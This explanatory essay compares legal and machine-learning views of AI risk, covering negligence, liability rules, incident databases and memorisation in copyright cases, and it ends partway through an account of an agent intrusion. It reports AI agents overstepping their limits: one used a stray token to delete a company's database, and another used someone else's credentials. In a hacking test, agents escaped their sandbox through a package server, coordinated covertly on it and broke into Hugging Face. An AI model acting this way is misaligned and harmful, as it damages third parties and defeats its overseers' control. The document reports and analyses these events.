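# How lawyers and machine learning researchers understand the risks of AI

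## What each profession means by risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already lose data and make unfair decisions, and many of the people who build them think later systems could do far worse. Lawyers and machine learning researchers do much of the work of describing these dangers, but they often mean different things by "AI risk". Lawyers write the rules and contracts, bring and defend lawsuits, and advise the companies that build or use AI. Many of them use "risk" to mean the chance that someone will be held legally responsible for a harm or a breach of duty (the liability view). Machine learning researchers design the systems, which are programs that learn patterns from data, and some specialise in how the systems go wrong. Many researchers use "risk" to mean what a system can do and the ways it can fail or people can misuse it (the capability view).

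On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent, a program that runs commands and uses other software to carry out a task without step-by-step instructions, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. A lawyer might note that a tool supplied by Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, erased PocketOS's data on the servers of its cloud provider, Railway, that PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and that which company pays will depend on the contracts and logs. A safety researcher might write that an agent working in a test environment hit a credential error, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to run an irreversible command on live data without checking what the command would affect.

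A lawyer's description of risk and a machine learning researcher's both fit the account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The lawyer's covers the parties, the loss and the written records. The researcher's covers a sequence of events that could happen again next week at a different company, and leaves out the parties. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote about both kinds of risk. Crane had contacted legal counsel and was documenting everything, and also thought that the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building the safeguards to do so safely.

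### Negligence, strict liability and design defect

David Partida, a New York litigator, used the PocketOS deletion to open *AI and the Law*, a series by the law firm Wilk Auslander on the disputes it expects. He first asks who is legally responsible, then whether the company that deployed the system acted reasonably. Both questions lead to negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone the careless party had a duty to protect.

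A claimant in negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it by doing less than a reasonable person would have done, that the breach caused the loss, and that the damage is of a kind existing law recognises as grounds for a claim, which lawyers call cognizable harm. In the PocketOS incident, lawyers could argue that the breach was by PocketOS, for leaving a powerful token where the agent could read it; by Railway, for a setup that, by Crane's account, allowed the deletion without confirmation; or by Cursor and Anthropic, for the agent's behaviour. All of these questions involve foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position should have expected this kind of harm. That person need not have predicted the nine seconds or the particular file.

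The best-known American answer to how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of the *Anna C* shared the blame for her loss in New York harbour in January 1944. A deckhand and a harbormaster had adjusted the lines that held a row of six barges to a pier. The row broke loose, and the *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller holed her. She sank with her cargo of flour. Her bargee, who was employed to look after her, had left twenty-one hours earlier and later lied about his absence.

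Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

Hand offered the formula tentatively and put no figures into it. The court decided the case on the circumstances of short winter days, wartime traffic and tugs constantly moving barges. It held that the owner should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether the same applied at night.

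The court also had to decide which damage the bargee's absence had caused. The harbormaster would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the lines, so the bargee's absence did not cause the breakaway, and the owner could recover the collision damage in full. But a man aboard would have noticed the leak and called the tugs, which had pumps, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

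To apply the formula to a deletion, suppose that asking for confirmation before every deletion costs a cloud company $20,000 a year (B), that the yearly chance of a disaster without it is one in ten (P), and that the disaster would cost $500,000 (L). P × L is then $50,000, which is more than B, so leaving the step out is negligent. If the chance is one in fifty, P × L is $10,000 and the same omission is reasonable. (This assumes that the step would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent half, only half of P × L counts.) The result therefore depends on P, which is usually unknown for a new technology, and the formula works poorly when L is an unprecedented catastrophe.

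Strict liability drops this comparison and makes a party responsible for a harm regardless of how much care it took. A design defect claim falls between strict liability and negligence. It alleges that a flaw in a product's design makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* sketches how a plaintiff could bring such a claim over an AI agent, by arguing that it had too few guardrails, allowed high-stakes actions without human approval, or was released without tests against foreseeable misuse. A court would then probably ask whether a safer alternative design was feasible, which brings back much of Hand's weighing. Full strict liability looks less likely in the United States. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that courts will impose it on AI makers under current law, at least if judges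 think AI is socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

### How English lawyers apply the old rules to AI

The most thorough recent exercise of this sort is an English legal statement on unintended harms from AI, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It doesn't bind courts, but there are few decided cases, and lawyers expect judges to read it. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who sat in the statement's expert group, summarises it as finding that ordinary contract and negligence law can deal with these harms.

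An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for it as an employer is for an employee's wrongs. An employer can still be liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. Every inquiry therefore leads back, in practice, to a human being or a company. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it produced the line that Live Science used in its headline, and the press called it a confession. In law it could not be one, because the agent is not a person. A researcher would be wary of it for another reason, which is that a model produces such text in response to the question, and the text may have little to do with why the agent ran the command.

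Who is liable depends on foreseeability and on position in the supply chain. Whittaker reports that courts would probably hold a careless user liable, as well as the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products, would usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. But the taskforce, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

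Strict liability applies narrowly in this scheme. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective products, which currently include AI in a robot or a machine but probably not software alone. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this. Under current English law, a company in PocketOS's position would therefore have to rely on contract and negligence.

Causation is harder to prove when nobody can reconstruct why a model produced an output. Courts usually ask whether the loss would have happened but for the breach, though they can use looser tests, such as whether the defendant materially contributed to the damage. Claimants can also recover less than their full loss, as the barge owner did. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) repeats the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI's route across soft tidal sands,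 knowing the hazard, and then claims the cost of recovering the car. The firm advises businesses to attend to governance, record-keeping, testing, oversight and contracts. Two of those might have saved PocketOS's database, while the others mostly help in a dispute after the loss.

That emphasis is typical of what commercial clients hear. *Unpacking Legal Exposure in AI*, a Greenberg Traurig guide by the lawyer Andrew Tibbetts, is a representative list of "AI exposure". It covers AI-specific statutes and their "high risk" categories, discrimination claims over software that screens job applicants, defamation in a model's output that tied a real person's name to a crime, implied warranties, copyright, patents, privacy law, and "AI washing", which is exaggerating what a company's AI does. The main remedy it offers is contract. Because the list is organized by branch of law, one technical fault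 can appear under several headings, while a dangerous ability that no branch of law covers is left out.

Tibbetts does recognize technical failures. The guide mentions a health tool that worked well on adults and poorly on children, and radiologists who abandoned their own correct judgments for an AI's plausible but wrong ones. It also uses the word "misalignment" for the gap between what users believe AI can do and what it reliably does. Safety researchers mean something else by the word, so a lawyer and a researcher could discuss misalignment for some time without noticing the difference.

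### Average error, capability and misalignment

For a long time "risk" in machine learning was simply a number. Take a model *f* that maps an input *x* to a prediction, and a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong the prediction is when the right answer is *y*. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ].

Researchers cannot compute a model's average loss over all the data it will be used on, so they compute the average over the *n* examples they have, called the empirical risk, and train the model to reduce it. A spam filter that misclassifies 30 of 1,000 messages has an empirical risk of 0.03 if each mistake counts as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0.

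This number reflects harm only through the loss function, which the researcher chooses. The average does not show whom the 30 mistakes affected, and it predicts little if next year's messages differ from last year's. Tibbetts' health tool could have scored very well on data mostly from adults. A court, by contrast, considers a claim by one of the 30 people affected.

Safety researchers have largely moved to a different vocabulary. A capability is something a system can do. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) roughly defines it as the system's performance ceiling. A failure mode is a specific way a system can go wrong, described by its mechanism. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not intend. Misuse requires a person with bad intentions. A capability evaluation tests, usually before release, whether a model can do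 something dangerous, such as give working instructions for making a toxic compound.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, is an example of such work. Some of the tests measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, an automated attacker succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and achieved 78.6% of its goals within 200 attempts. Added safeguards cut those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. In coding tests, the same kind of attacker never succeeded. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test gave the attacker unusually favourable conditions.

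In Hand's terms, each of these percentages is a rough P for a stated attacker in a stated setting. The table gives no L and identifies no victim, so a lawyer cannot learn from it what 57.1% means for a client. The evaluators could not have supplied L, because the loss depends on what a customer later connects to the model.

The same system card, from February 2026, describes behaviour much like the PocketOS agent's. During trials inside the company, staff asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It lacked credentials, and instead of asking for them it found and used an access token that belonged to someone else. Another time it shut down all of a user's processes because one seemed broken. Anthropic judged the model about as well aligned as its best recent predecessors, and less likely than earlier ones to take directly destructive actions. The trial incidents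 do not establish what happened at PocketOS two months later. A researcher would see them as a known failure mode that needs to happen less often, while a litigator would look to them for evidence of whether later harm was foreseeable.

Safety researchers worry more about misuse when a model is more general, because more people can use it for more bad purposes. The taskforce, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, concluded that a developer is less exposed in that case: the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before liability would arise". There is a case for that rule, since the maker of an all-purpose tool has less control over any one use of it, but it means that a developer's legal exposure can fall as the range of possible misuse grows.

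### What safety researchers count as safety

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what belongs to the field of AI safety. The simple answer, which many researchers would endorse if asked, is that any project belongs if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. Bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation would then count as much as engineered pandemics. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that, in practice, people in the field often apply narrower concepts. One restricts safety mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They cite an influential definition that emphasizes "long-term and long-tail risks", and a research forum that says it was founded because of the threat of powerful misaligned AI. The other concept treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical and policy work that uses no engineering methods.

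Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely on definitions, mission statements and influential papers, and did not count papers or survey anyone. Their evidence is good for showing how prominent people define AI safety, but weaker for showing what most researchers do. They also want the field to adopt the broad definition. Still, a lawyer who hears that a product has passed its "safety" tests would be unwise to assume that anyone looked for discrimination.

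Even the broad definition leaves out much of the law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that proposals for accountability aim mainly at justice for people harmed by AI, which is a separate goal from reducing harm. On their account, compensating a claimant is therefore not safety work unless the prospect of paying makes potential defendants more careful.

### Risk to society and risk to the institution

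The idea that researchers worry about harm while lawyers worry about being blamed for it is a rough version of a distinction made by scholars of regulation. *A theory of risk colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) separates societal risks, which are threats to members of society and their environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to the organisations that regulate societal risks and to the legitimacy of their rules and methods. In a short article for a London School of Economics magazine (2006), Henry Rothstein gives liabilities, bureaucratic failure and loss of reputation as examples of institutional risk.

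In their theory, no regulator can prevent every harm, and as governments demand more openness and accountability, each failure becomes more visible and so more dangerous to the regulator. Talking in terms of risk helps the regulator, because giving a probability of harm means accepting in advance that some things will go wrong. But the regulator's concern with protecting itself then starts to shape which threats to the public get attention. Rothstein gives the examples of local authorities that took down hanging baskets although there had been no accidents, and hospitals where caesarean sections rose although legal claims were falling.

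The distinction fits Greenberg Traurig's exposure list well, since nearly everything on it is a threat to the client, but it fits the legal profession as a whole much less well. Rothstein and colleagues wrote about regulators, whereas a private company faces suits from the people it has hurt, and one purpose of those suits is to make the company pay for harm to others. When this works, the risk to the company rises and falls with the risk to others. The two diverge when nobody can sue, the law does not recognise the harm, or the damage exceeds anything the company could pay. A researcher who writes a system card for an AI developer also deals with both kinds of risk, describing a danger to the public while managing the developer's reputation.

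Medicine offers a hopeful precedent. In a talk summarised in the same LSE magazine, Charles Vincent of Imperial College London recalled that lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s helped start hospital risk management. At first it was almost entirely legal and financial, but it gradually came to address clinical problems, which drew attention to patient safety.

### Divisions inside each profession

Litigators work backwards from a loss, and how they see risk depends on which side they represent. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that with Washington deadlocked, such firms can act almost as "private attorneys general", which makes liability a way to protect the public. Partida writes for businesses that expect to be in the dispute. In-house counsel, who work for one company, and the outside firms that advise them try to settle who pays before a loss happens. Lander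 & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* starts from the same PocketOS deletion and treats it as a problem of contract drafting. Regulators also act in advance, but they act for the public and don't need a claimant.

Legal scholars can question the framework itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* (2023), Daria Kim objects to calling AI autonomous and unpredictable, because the words suggest that humans have lost control and can lead courts to miss a human cause. Kim argues that machine learning is fitting models to data, and that many people's conduct causes harm through AI applications. "Model fitting" now seems an inadequate description of an agent that finds a token and deletes a database. Kim's legal point still holds, because the more steps a system takes alone, the more it matters who gave it access. The taskforce, by contrast, defines AI by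 its autonomy, but it still finds people to hold responsible. A small number of lawyers work directly on AI safety and belong to none of these groups.

The main division among researchers is the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, between safety and fairness. Safety researchers tend to study severe harms, including ones that have not happened yet. Fairness researchers study how a system's errors and benefits fall on different groups, often in systems already in use. Courts have long recognised discrimination as a harm, so fairness researchers may have the least trouble of all researchers explaining the injury to a lawyer. Many other machine learning researchers work on neither and use "risk" only in the statistical sense, in which lower risk means a better model, whether or not anyone is in danger.

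### Probability and severity

Most people in both professions could accept the definition of risk in the EU's AI Act. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. Those are Hand's P and L, and safety engineers estimate the same two quantities when they analyse a hazard. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act essentially product safety legislation, with stricter requirements for higher risks. Under the Act, a spam filter faces few or no requirements.

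The Act's definition of risk leaves out the burden of precautions (B) and does not settle who pays for harm. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the taskforce made the second point about the whole Act, which regulates AI extensively but does not deal with liability in private law. Lawyers and safety researchers can also agree on the definition and still focus on different halves of it, the severity of harm and its probability. After an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the company got its data back because Railway kept disaster backups that the agent had not reached. PocketOS was left with the cost of the disruption and an outage, which OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts at thirty hours. For a lawyer, the recovery makes the claim much smaller.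 For a safety researcher, it changes very little, since another agent that finds a stray token is as likely as before to use it.

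## Which AI harms reach American courts: 559 opinions compared with an incident database

If PocketOS settles with its suppliers or never sues them, no judge will write about the deleted database, although the OECD already lists the deletion as an AI incident. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu and Hutson (2026) and two colleagues at the University of Washington examined how closely the AI disputes that reach federal judges resemble the AI harms that people report. They collected the written decisions in which American federal judges dealt with AI, sorted them by subject, and compared them with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm.

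### Choosing and coding the opinions

An opinion is a judge's written decision, which sets out the facts of a dispute, its history in the courts and the reasons for the ruling. The team searched GovInfo, the federal government's free archive, for opinions with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages. Their last search, on 25 April 2026, returned 727 opinions. One author read each of them and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559, the oldest from 2006. The number has more than doubled since 2023.

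To sort the opinions, the team started from a 2017 list of AI policy problems by Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubts that courts will impose strict liability on AI makers. Calo's headings covered safety and certification, the use of force, fairness, privacy and power, and the effects of automation on jobs and taxes. The team tested them on five random batches of ten opinions, revising them after each batch. They found no litigation on safety and certification, and too little on lost jobs to justify a category. No dispute was specifically about whether a model is safe enough to release, which is one of the first questions a safety researcher would ask. Yu and Hutson add that courts are not equipped to issue general safety certificates.

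OpenAI's language model GPT-5 then labelled the remaining opinions, and two people coded a random 50 by hand as a check. The authors report the agreement as kappa, which corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of opinions on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Coders who agree on 90% of opinions, when chance would give 30%, score 0.86, which is also the score the team reports for topics. It reports 0.94 for the type of AI system and litigant, and 0.84 for each party's relation to the AI, which it checked on 70 opinions. These scores are high, but a random sample of 50 opinions would include only about two on discrimination, so the check shows little about how well GPT-5 recognised the rarer topics.

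| Topic | Opinions | Share of all 559 | Share of the 342 where AI itself is at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in court proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | – |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | 39.5% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | 25.1% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | 12.6% |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | 11.1% |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | 5.3% |

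The paper's text calculates percentages from all 559 opinions, but its summary table uses 469, so intellectual property is 24.15% in the text and 28.79% in the table. The table's total works only if AI in court proceedings accounts for 127 opinions. The text gives 217, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The other six counts are the same with either total. For litigants and technologies, the authors divide by 342, the number of opinions left after excluding AI in court proceedings. That is the better total for asking what people sue over, because most of the excluded opinions concern a party who filed AI-written documents in an otherwise ordinary lawsuit.

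Many of the remaining opinions are about commerce. In 57 of the 135 intellectual property opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another, typically over a patent, a trademark or a trade secret. In only 29 was the plaintiff someone affected by an AI system, such as a music publisher whose lyrics had gone into a model's training data. Consumer protection cases are mostly about what companies said about their AI. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Click Profit*, for example, the court found that the defendants had made false or unsupported claims about using AI to pick profitable products to sell online. Harmful conduct, the topic closest to physical injury, includes a negligence claim against a railway that allegedly relied on automated track monitoring instead of fences, but also a company's complaint that another firm had used its AI service without paying.

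These opinions contain little about failure modes. Of the 342, 136 (about four in ten) describe the technology simply as AI, with little or no further detail. *Pritchard v. Thompson*, a patent case, refers only to "AI-enabled dash cameras".

### Two lists that do not line up

The team used the incident database as it stood on 16 March 2026. Each incident had a label from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a classification of AI risks, and one person matched those labels to the court topics by comparing their descriptions. The percentages in the paper imply a total of 988 incidents.

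| Incident category | Incidents (of 988) | Closest court topic | Opinions (of 559) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures and limits of AI systems | 261 (26.42%) | none | – |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 (19.53%) | split between several | – |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 147 (14.88%) | justice and equity | 22 (3.94%) |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 (8.50%) | none | – |
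| Privacy and security | 76 (7.69%) | data protection | 43 (7.69%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2 (0.20%) | intellectual property | 135 (24.15%) |

Privacy has the same share, 7.69%, in both datasets, but this is a coincidence, and the two categories cover different things. The incident category includes events such as an AI system inferring private facts about someone, which rarely appear in the court cases. The court cases are mostly about whether a company collected data without consent.

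The top row is the least reliable, although it looks the most damning. "No counterpart" means that no court topic has a similar description, but judges may still have dealt with AI failures. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, people sued over MiDAS, an automated system that flagged unemployment claims as possibly fraudulent. A researcher would file that under system failure, but the plaintiffs alleged breaches of due process and civil rights. The railway case would be reclassified in the same way. Yu and Hutson recognise that incident lists group events by harm and technology, while courts group them by the legal ground for suing. Re-sorting the 342 opinions by mechanism would reveal some failures, though the missing technical detail would make this hard.

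Part of the remaining gap comes from how the two collections were compiled. Volunteers and editors build the incident database largely from press reports, so it favours events that make news. A novelist whose book was used to train a model suffers no single newsworthy event, which may be why the devaluation category has only two entries. The study covers only federal opinions, although many injury claims go to state courts. Its two search terms miss opinions that refer to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". Cases that settle early may leave no written decision, while one long patent dispute can produce several. Lawsuits also lag behind products. Of the 44 opinions about generative AI, which produces text or images, 25 date from 2025.

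Discrimination makes up a much larger share of incidents than of opinions, whichever of the paper's bases is used to calculate the shares. This gap is harder to attribute to differences between the categories, because both lists have a discrimination category with roughly the same meaning.

### How a harm drops out

Yu and Hutson attribute much of the mismatch to legal barriers that stop a claim before a judge considers what the AI did. They identified these barriers by reading the arguments in the opinions and did not count how many claims each one ended, so their paper explains how the barriers work but not which matters most.

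**Actual injury.** Negligence requires an actual loss, so risk alone ordinarily gives no claim. In Hand's terms, a company can omit a low-cost precaution against a likely and serious disaster, so that B is far below P × L, and still owe no damages if the disaster never happens.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must also have standing. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Divino Group v. Google*, LGBTQ+ video makers alleged that YouTube's automated moderation wrongly flagged their work as sexually explicit. Video makers in that position can at least point to lost viewers. A researcher who used a thousand test videos to show that the filter misjudged such material far more often than other videos would have no standing to sue, because the filter's errors did not injure the researcher.

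**Jurisdiction and arbitration.** A company can object that it has too little connection with the state where the plaintiff sued, a common argument when the service runs online from somewhere else. It can also point to its terms of service, which often require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator. A judge who enforces such a clause writes about the contract, and the arbitrator decides the claims about the AI in a decision that is usually private.

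**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted content linked to terrorist attacks. The Second Circuit held that Section 230 barred their claims, so it never decided whether the recommendations had caused any harm, which is a central question for researchers who study recommendation systems. Yu and Hutson found 27 opinions in which people had sued platforms over systems that recommend, rank or moderate content, and reported that defendants in such cases regularly invoke the statute.

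Section 230 probably gives chatbots less protection. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) makes the usual argument that the law covers what users post, whereas a chatbot's answer is created by the company's own product. If courts agree, Section 230 will be less of a barrier to lawsuits over chatbots than to lawsuits over social media feeds.

**Proof of intent.** *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a Supreme Court case about a written test for police recruits, established that a claim under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof of discriminatory intent, not just unequal results. Intent is hard to prove about a model, which may produce unequal results that nobody at the company wanted. Yu and Hutson extend the point to employment law, but this is too broad because federal employment statutes allow some claims based on unequal effects alone. The hiring suit against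 Workday has taken that route. The intent requirement therefore explains part of the gap in discrimination cases. Yu and Hutson also suggest that such harms are often scattered and individual, which makes it difficult for those affected to sue as a group.

Plaintiffs adapt to all this by suing over whatever the law makes easiest to prove. For example, a fairness researcher studying facial recognition would start with its error rates for different groups, but 23 of the 25 opinions the study found about biometric systems involve privacy. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue when a company takes their facial geometry without permission, so the lawsuits concern how the company got the data, and the error rate may never come up.

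Near misses do not get past the first of these barriers. When Claude Opus 4.6 used somebody else's access token during Anthropic's internal trials, no outsider lost anything, so no outsider had a claim. The hacking incidents of 2026, by contrast, had identifiable victims. Near misses are valuable to safety researchers because they reveal a failure while there is still time to fix it. They are also usually more common than disasters, so they give a better estimate of how often the failure occurs. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before a threatened harm happens, but only if the plaintiff shows that the threat is concrete and imminent. Government agencies face fewer of these obstacles. They were plaintiffs in 21 of the 342 opinions, and the examples Yu and Hutson give concern false statements about AI.

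### Memorised text: a copy or a probability

Copyright claims pass through most of these filters. Copying without permission is itself a legal wrong, so the owner can sue without waiting for further injury. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law. An author whose book ended up in a training set never accepted the developer's terms of service, and so never agreed to arbitration. This helps explain why copyright appears in so many opinions but hardly at all in the incident database.

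It also makes copyright a good place to compare how the two professions see the same phenomenon. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It normally learns general patterns, but it sometimes learns particular passages so closely that it can reproduce them word for word, which researchers call memorisation. A copyright lawyer wants to know whether such a model contains a copy.

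On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that a language model can contain song lyrics. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that GEMA had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and had received text that was exact or only slightly altered. The court compared the answers with the originals. It ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex, according to PwC's *LG München*, and concluded that the text must be in the model.

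The rest followed from a broad reading of "reproduction" in European copyright law. OpenAI had argued that ChatGPT merely strings likely words together. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court thought it did not matter that the model holds the lyrics as probability values, because users can get them out again. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) translates a passage in which the court says that how memorisation works in detail can remain open. That would startle a machine learning researcher, but the legal question required only that the lyrics went into the model and came out again.

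The court accepted that an exception for text and data mining allows a developer to assemble training data, but held that it does not cover memorisation in the trained model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and their answers, to disclose how it had used the lyrics and what it had earned, and to pay damages. The ruling is under appeal.

A researcher's version of the question has a number for an answer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a team that included law professors, tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took a stretch of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they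 moved ten characters along and did it again, to the end of the book. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

A model that gives every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce a 50-token passage only about once in 200 attempts, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model's chance of reproducing it was at least 0.1%, or one in a thousand. To check that luck could not produce such scores, they ran the same test on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came near the threshold. The Munich judges also ruled out chance, based on the lyrics themselves.

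On average, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages the team sampled at random from Books3, but memorisation varied widely between books. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, passages with a p of at least 1% covered 90.89% of the text, and passages with a p of at least 50% covered 43.26%. Given the first few words, the model generated nearly the whole novel. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the figures were 0.38% and 0.12%. Kadrey is a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of the lawsuits in Yu and Hutson's collection. Memorisation also varied by model. Pythia 12B, a smaller model trained on the same collection, had memorised almost none of *Harry Potter*. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial chatbots and recovered up to 95.8% of a book from one, despite its safeguards.

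These numbers don't fit either side's account in court. Developers cite low averages to call memorisation a rare bug, and authors describe models as giant copying machines. Copyright cases concern particular works, so an average of 0.6% does not settle the claim of an owner whose novel the model can recite.

The probability is also relevant to who is responsible. The Munich court held OpenAI liable for ChatGPT's answers because simple requests had produced them, and thought that responsibility could pass to a user who deliberately provoked a copy. Cooper and colleagues make a similar distinction for American law. A passage with a p of 50% appears after two attempts on average, which makes the copying look like the model's ordinary behaviour. At 0.1%, a user needs a thousand attempts on average and begins to look like the person making the copy. But if users sent a million such prompts, a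 p of 0.1% would still produce about a thousand copies, and some methods of generating text can produce a low-probability passage on the first try.

No measurement settles how much memorisation makes a model a copy, and courts have disagreed about whether a model can be one. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, an English judge held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because, according to Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the model did not store the pictures. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* warns against reading this ruling and the German one as simple opposites, since the courts had different evidence before them. GEMA could show the judges the product reproducing its own lyrics.

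German judges have since relied more on the research. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Munich court largely upheld a second GEMA claim, against the music generator Suno. According to Conventus Law, the court this time took its definition of memorisation from the computer science literature in evidence, under which a model memorises a work when its parameters take in at least part of its content, beyond the patterns a model normally extracts.

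The EU's highest court may not resolve the matter soon. The Munich judges expected a pending Hungarian case against Google to clarify the law. But *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), the advisory opinion that precedes the judgment, treats the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing in the case supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles.

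American authors face a similar difficulty of proof, which grows with the number of plaintiffs. Many of them sue as a class, which lets people with the same complaint share one case, and Yu and Hutson found 37 class actions among the suits by individuals. A class must have questions in common, and Cooper and colleagues argue that memorisation is a poor candidate because it varies from book to book and from model to model. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* but very little of most of the other plaintiffs' books in *Kadrey*. Each author might therefore need a separate measurement and perhaps a separate lawsuit. Anthropic paid authors and publishers $1.5 billion, which VandeHei and Allen call the biggest copyright settlement in history, to settle a dispute over pirated copies it had downloaded. Every author on the list could make that complaint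 without anyone testing what the model had memorised.

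## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The break-in happened over one long weekend, during an internal OpenAI test of the agents' hacking ability. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and OpenAI took another week to realise that its own agents were responsible.

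### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks that each ask a model to turn a software flaw into a working attack. A model shows success by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. To contain the models, it relied on a sandbox, a group of isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. The models could still use an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could fetch files from the internet.

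According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server to make it pass their requests to the internet. They also used the server as a message board, although each was supposed to be working alone. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board, of which 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents got into Hugging Face by combining login credentials that its users had exposed in public with flaws in how the site processes uploaded data. They ran their own commands on 41 of the worker processes that handle its datasets, gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems, and downloaded four private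 code repositories.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time a team at OpenAI notices the messages and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alarm goes off. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop |
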